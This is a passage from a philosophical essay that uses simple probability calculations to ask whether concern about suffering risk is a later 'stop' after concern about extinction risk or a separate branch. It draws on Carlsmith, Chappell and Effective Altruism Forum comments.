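In *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith dislikes the word "train" more than the word "crazy". He thinks there is no single train, order of stops or destination, and he prefers to imagine a wilderness with many paths. People can reject many of the ideas associated with longtermism and still run into the same puzzles by another route. His examples are living in a computer simulation, influencing events one cannot cause, and ethics in an infinite universe, but his objection applies to suffering risk as well.

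A small calculation shows what difference the shape makes. Let C stand for the premises that both arguments need, such as that the future could be vast and that people should maximise expected value. Let A stand for the premises that only the extinction argument needs, chiefly that adding happy lives makes the world better. Let B stand for the premises that only the suffering argument needs, such as that astronomical suffering is likely enough to worry about. Suppose someone gives C a probability of 0.5, A 0.8 and B 0.2, and treats the three as independent. An argument of this kind is sound if all its premises are true, so the extinction argument is sound with probability

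0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4,

and the suffering argument with probability

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

If suffering risk were a later step in a single line of argument, the suffering argument would also require A, and its probability would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. The initial figures are close, but new information affects them very differently.

| What the person learns | Extinction argument | Suffering argument, on a fork | Suffering argument, on a single line |
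|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A is false | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B is false | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| C is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The extinction argument is unsound, but not why | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Someone might reject A because she accepts the procreation asymmetry. If the two arguments form a single line, she then has no reason to think about suffering risk, but if they fork, the suffering argument is just as probable as before. If she learns only that the extinction argument fails somewhere, the suffering argument loses some but not all of its probability, because the fault may lie in C.

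So anyone who wants to work on extinction risk and ignore suffering risk needs an objection to B. They might object that software cannot suffer, or that nobody has a workable way to reduce the risk. An objection to all speculation about the far future is an objection to C, and it would also count against work on extinction, at least when the case for that work depends on future generations. Calling suffering risk "one stop too far" gives no reason to ignore it unless the speaker explains which premise is wrong.

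In a review that McLaughlin discusses, Alexander set out a position that might avoid some of the conclusions he disliked, then wrote, "I'm not sure I want to play the philosophy game." This response is candid, but it doesn't favour extinction risk over suffering risk. Someone who declines to follow philosophical arguments when they become too strange can decline Bostrom's as easily as Daniel's.

A reason aimed at B doesn't have to mark a sharp boundary. A donor might decide to support work only on dangers to which several independent forecasters have given a probability above 1%. She may have no special reason to choose 1% over 2%, but Williams's point about arbitrary lines supports her rule, because she has good grounds for wanting outside evidence and can keep to the rule. She has to apply it evenly, though, which might also rule out some of her favourite extinction projects.

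She also doesn't have to choose between full commitment and none. Carlsmith complains that in the train metaphor a passenger must be either on or off, whereas people can take an idea seriously enough to study it without reorganising their lives around it. He needs much more conviction to act on a strange idea than to think about it. Chappell proposes dividing resources among moral outlooks in rough proportion to how credible they are. Someone who found the extinction argument four times as credible as the suffering argument might then split $1,000 into $800 for extinction risk and $200 for suffering risk. Any such division is somewhat arbitrary, as Chappell admits, but if one outlook is mistaken, only its share can be wasted.

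### Reasoning backward from an absurd conclusion

People also use the train to argue in the opposite direction. They reason that if concern about extinction leads to concern about suffering simulations spread across the galaxy, and the second concern is absurd, then perhaps something was wrong with the first. This is a legitimate way to reason, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, but it is hard to find out which premise is false.

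In the example, suppose someone learns only that the suffering argument is unsound. Beforehand, the probability of this was 0.9. The extinction argument survives only in the cases where C and A are true and B is false, which have a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that the extinction argument is sound therefore becomes

0.32 / 0.9 ≈ 0.36,

down from 0.4. The fall is small because B was doubtful to begin with and is the most likely culprit.

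The result changes a lot if B is more probable. In general, the new probability of the extinction argument is CA(1 − B) / (1 − CB), where each letter is the probability of the premises it names.

| Probability of B | Extinction argument before | Extinction argument after learning that the suffering argument is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
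| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

When B is certain, the later stop adds no premise that anyone could doubt, which is the situation McLaughlin describes. Rejecting the later conclusion then means rejecting C, and the extinction argument fails too. This is awkward for anyone who defends suffering risk by saying, as Daniel does, that it requires little beyond what people who worry about AI already believe. The better that defence works, the more a false conclusion about suffering would undermine the extinction argument.

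Finding a conclusion absurd is weaker evidence than learning that it is false. Suppose an unsound argument is twice as likely as a sound one to have a conclusion that feels absurd. In the original example, the feeling would lower the probability of the suffering argument from 0.1 to about 0.05, and that of the extinction argument from 0.4 to about 0.38. Whether even these reductions are justified depends on how reliable such feelings are about unprecedented events.

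A and B may not be independent either. A includes the premise that the future will be worth having, which is harder to believe if astronomical suffering is likely. Suppose B has a probability of 0.6 if A is false but only 0.1 if A is true. Its overall probability is still 0.2, but learning that the suffering argument is unsound now leaves the extinction argument at exactly 0.4, because C becomes less likely, A becomes more likely, and the two effects cancel out. If A and B conflicted even more strongly, learning that the suffering argument is unsound would make the extinction argument more probable.

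The journalist Stephen Bush reasoned backward in this way when he reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, for the Financial Times. By McLaughlin's account, Bush complained that the book's arguments imply he and his partner are wrong to stay childless and spend their money on themselves, an implication MacAskill officially denies. McLaughlin thinks it is entirely reasonable for readers to reject the whole approach if they dislike where its logic is heading.

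But the implication Bush dislikes comes from the claim that creating happy lives makes the world better, and the suffering argument doesn't need that claim. A reader could also accept the claim, deny that parents have a duty to act on it, and so keep both arguments. Other unwelcome conclusions count against other premises.

| Conclusion that seems absurd | Premise it counts against | Effect on the extinction argument | Effect on the suffering argument |
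|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who could have a happy child do wrong by staying childless | Creating happy lives adds value | Loses its astronomical stakes | None |
| Enough barely good lives make up for any amount of agony | Happiness can always outweigh suffering | Fails if the future contains too much agony | None, or a slight gain |
| People should press the double-or-nothing button again and again | People should maximise expected value | Weaker | Weaker |
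| A computer program can be in agony | Artificial sentience is possible | Loses its largest estimates | Loses many of its scenarios |
| It would be best to end all life painlessly | Only suffering counts | None | Loses one possible foundation, but not the only one |

Only the button and the suffering program count significantly against both arguments. Someone who stops following the reasoning because of the childless couple or the barely good lives has, if anything, moved closer to people who worry mainly about suffering.

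In a comment on *When to get off the train to crazy town*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that applies Cotra's image to career choices, a reader named Alene says she follows utilitarianism about 90% of the time. She mainly gets off at the claim that adding a unit of joy to a happy being is as good as relieving an unhappy one of a unit of suffering. She would rather relieve the suffering. This preference doesn't commit her to working on suffering risk, and she likes the idea of a universe filled with blissful minds. But if a single line ran from utilitarianism through extinction to suffering, getting off early should have left her further from a focus on suffering, and she ended up nearer to it.

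### Arriving from somewhere else

Some people come to worry about suffering risk without first worrying about extinction risk. Tomasik, for example, came to it from concern for insects and other wild animals. Concern for animals can be a slippery slope too. Chappell recalls that in 2015 Alexander described a dilemma in which either non-human animals don't matter at all, or there are so many of them that they swamp every other moral concern. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the correct weight for an animal were exactly the one that justified a balanced approach. The reasoning that leads from hens to insects can lead on to simulated minds, and no step requires the premise that creating happy lives is good or that human extinction would be a loss.

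The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, follows this line much further. He starts with Vasco Grilo, who recommended donations for the welfare of shrimp until he began to count nematodes, tiny worms of which the soil contains roughly a billion per person. Grilo then concluded that charities that help people did more good than the shrimp charity because they reduce the number of nematodes, whose lives may be bad. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the Earth also has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If there is one chance in 10¹⁰ that atoms are conscious, and their capacity for welfare would then be 10⁻¹⁰ of a person's, they matter in expectation as much as

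10⁵⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10³⁰

people. A single brain might contain an even larger number of overlapping minds, and infinite time in hell would outweigh any finite number. Hell is the only one of his stops that consists of unlimited suffering, and it recommends missionary work.

These stops have different, sometimes opposite, practical implications. Grilo replied to the post that he had become very uncertain whether saving human lives increases or decreases the number of nematodes. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people should therefore be longtermists and work mostly on reducing existential risk, since later generations will be better placed to help atoms, or whatever else turns out to matter. This makes existential risk his last stop, after the worms and the atoms, whereas it was the first stop Cotra's economists refused to go to. If the same concern can come first or last, the order reflects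 the narrator's choice and is little evidence of which ideas depend on which.

His solution also leaves open whether to prioritize humanity's survival or preventing suffering. A commenter called titotal objected that many of these lines of thought imply that human existence does more harm than good, so that a large future for humanity would be the worst possible outcome. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked what makes a view with that implication crazier than one that implies the opposite. Longtermism alone doesn't settle which should come first, because both are ways of caring about the distant future.

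### Do people in fact slide?

The causal version of the slope is more plausible than the logical one. Anyone who has accepted the extinction argument has learned to multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes, and to treat beings who don't exist yet as morally important. These habits make the suffering argument easier to understand and make it seem less outlandish. The extinction argument has also produced conferences, forums and funders that are open to unusual ideas about the far future. In Volokh's terms, this lowers the cost of the next step, because a researcher who wants to discuss suffering in simulations already has an audience that takes simulations seriously.

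The order in which people meet the two ideas may also matter, because someone who has just accepted one conclusion may be readier to accept the next. For those who first heard of suffering risk in Daniel's talk, "next stop" could accurately describe how it felt.

*When to get off the train to crazy town* offers some informal evidence of a slide. Its author has the impression that people who have been involved in effective altruism for longer are willing to accept stranger views, and that the "further towns" are growing disproportionately fast. But its examples of further towns are longtermism, AI safety and biosecurity, so this is evidence of movement towards extinction risk, not beyond it.

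Such an impression could also be right even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose 100 people join a movement and 30 of them are comfortable with strange ideas. Five years later, 25 of these 30 remain, but only 10 of the other 70. The comfortable members now make up 25 of 35, or 71%, compared with 30% at the start. An observer would see that experienced members hold stranger views, although nobody's views had changed. To distinguish a change in people's views from a difference in who stays, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions several years apart, including those who had left. To test the claim about suffering risk, they would also have to ask whether people had first taken suffering risk or extinction risk seriously.

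People sometimes retreat from extreme conclusions, too. A reader named Saulius commented under the same post that he once thought his life's goal should be to make a "hedonium shockwave" more likely, meaning an AI that fills the universe as fast as possible with simple minds in constant bliss. This is one of the most extreme conclusions of the total view. He then noticed that he was doing nothing about it and that the prospect seemed sad to him. He decided that utilitarianism only approximated his values, and did so poorly in extreme cases.

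People have most reason to fear a slide from wanting to prevent suffering to wanting to end humanity. Titotal says he doesn't want a miscalculation to lead someone to try this. Chappell's essay suggests where to put a barrier. He welcomes speculative reasoning when it protects against a wider range of moral disasters, but would keep it out of practice when it recommends violence or gambles with everyone's existence. He argues that calculations in favour of breaking ordinary moral rules are so often mistaken that people should expect such acts to do more harm than good, even when the sums seem to support them. This barrier would allow research on how to prevent astronomical suffering but rule out any attempt to hasten extinction. The distinction is reasonable in Williams's sense. It also has a good chance of being effective, because a person can recognise an act of violence without deciding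 how much happiness outweighs a unit of suffering.
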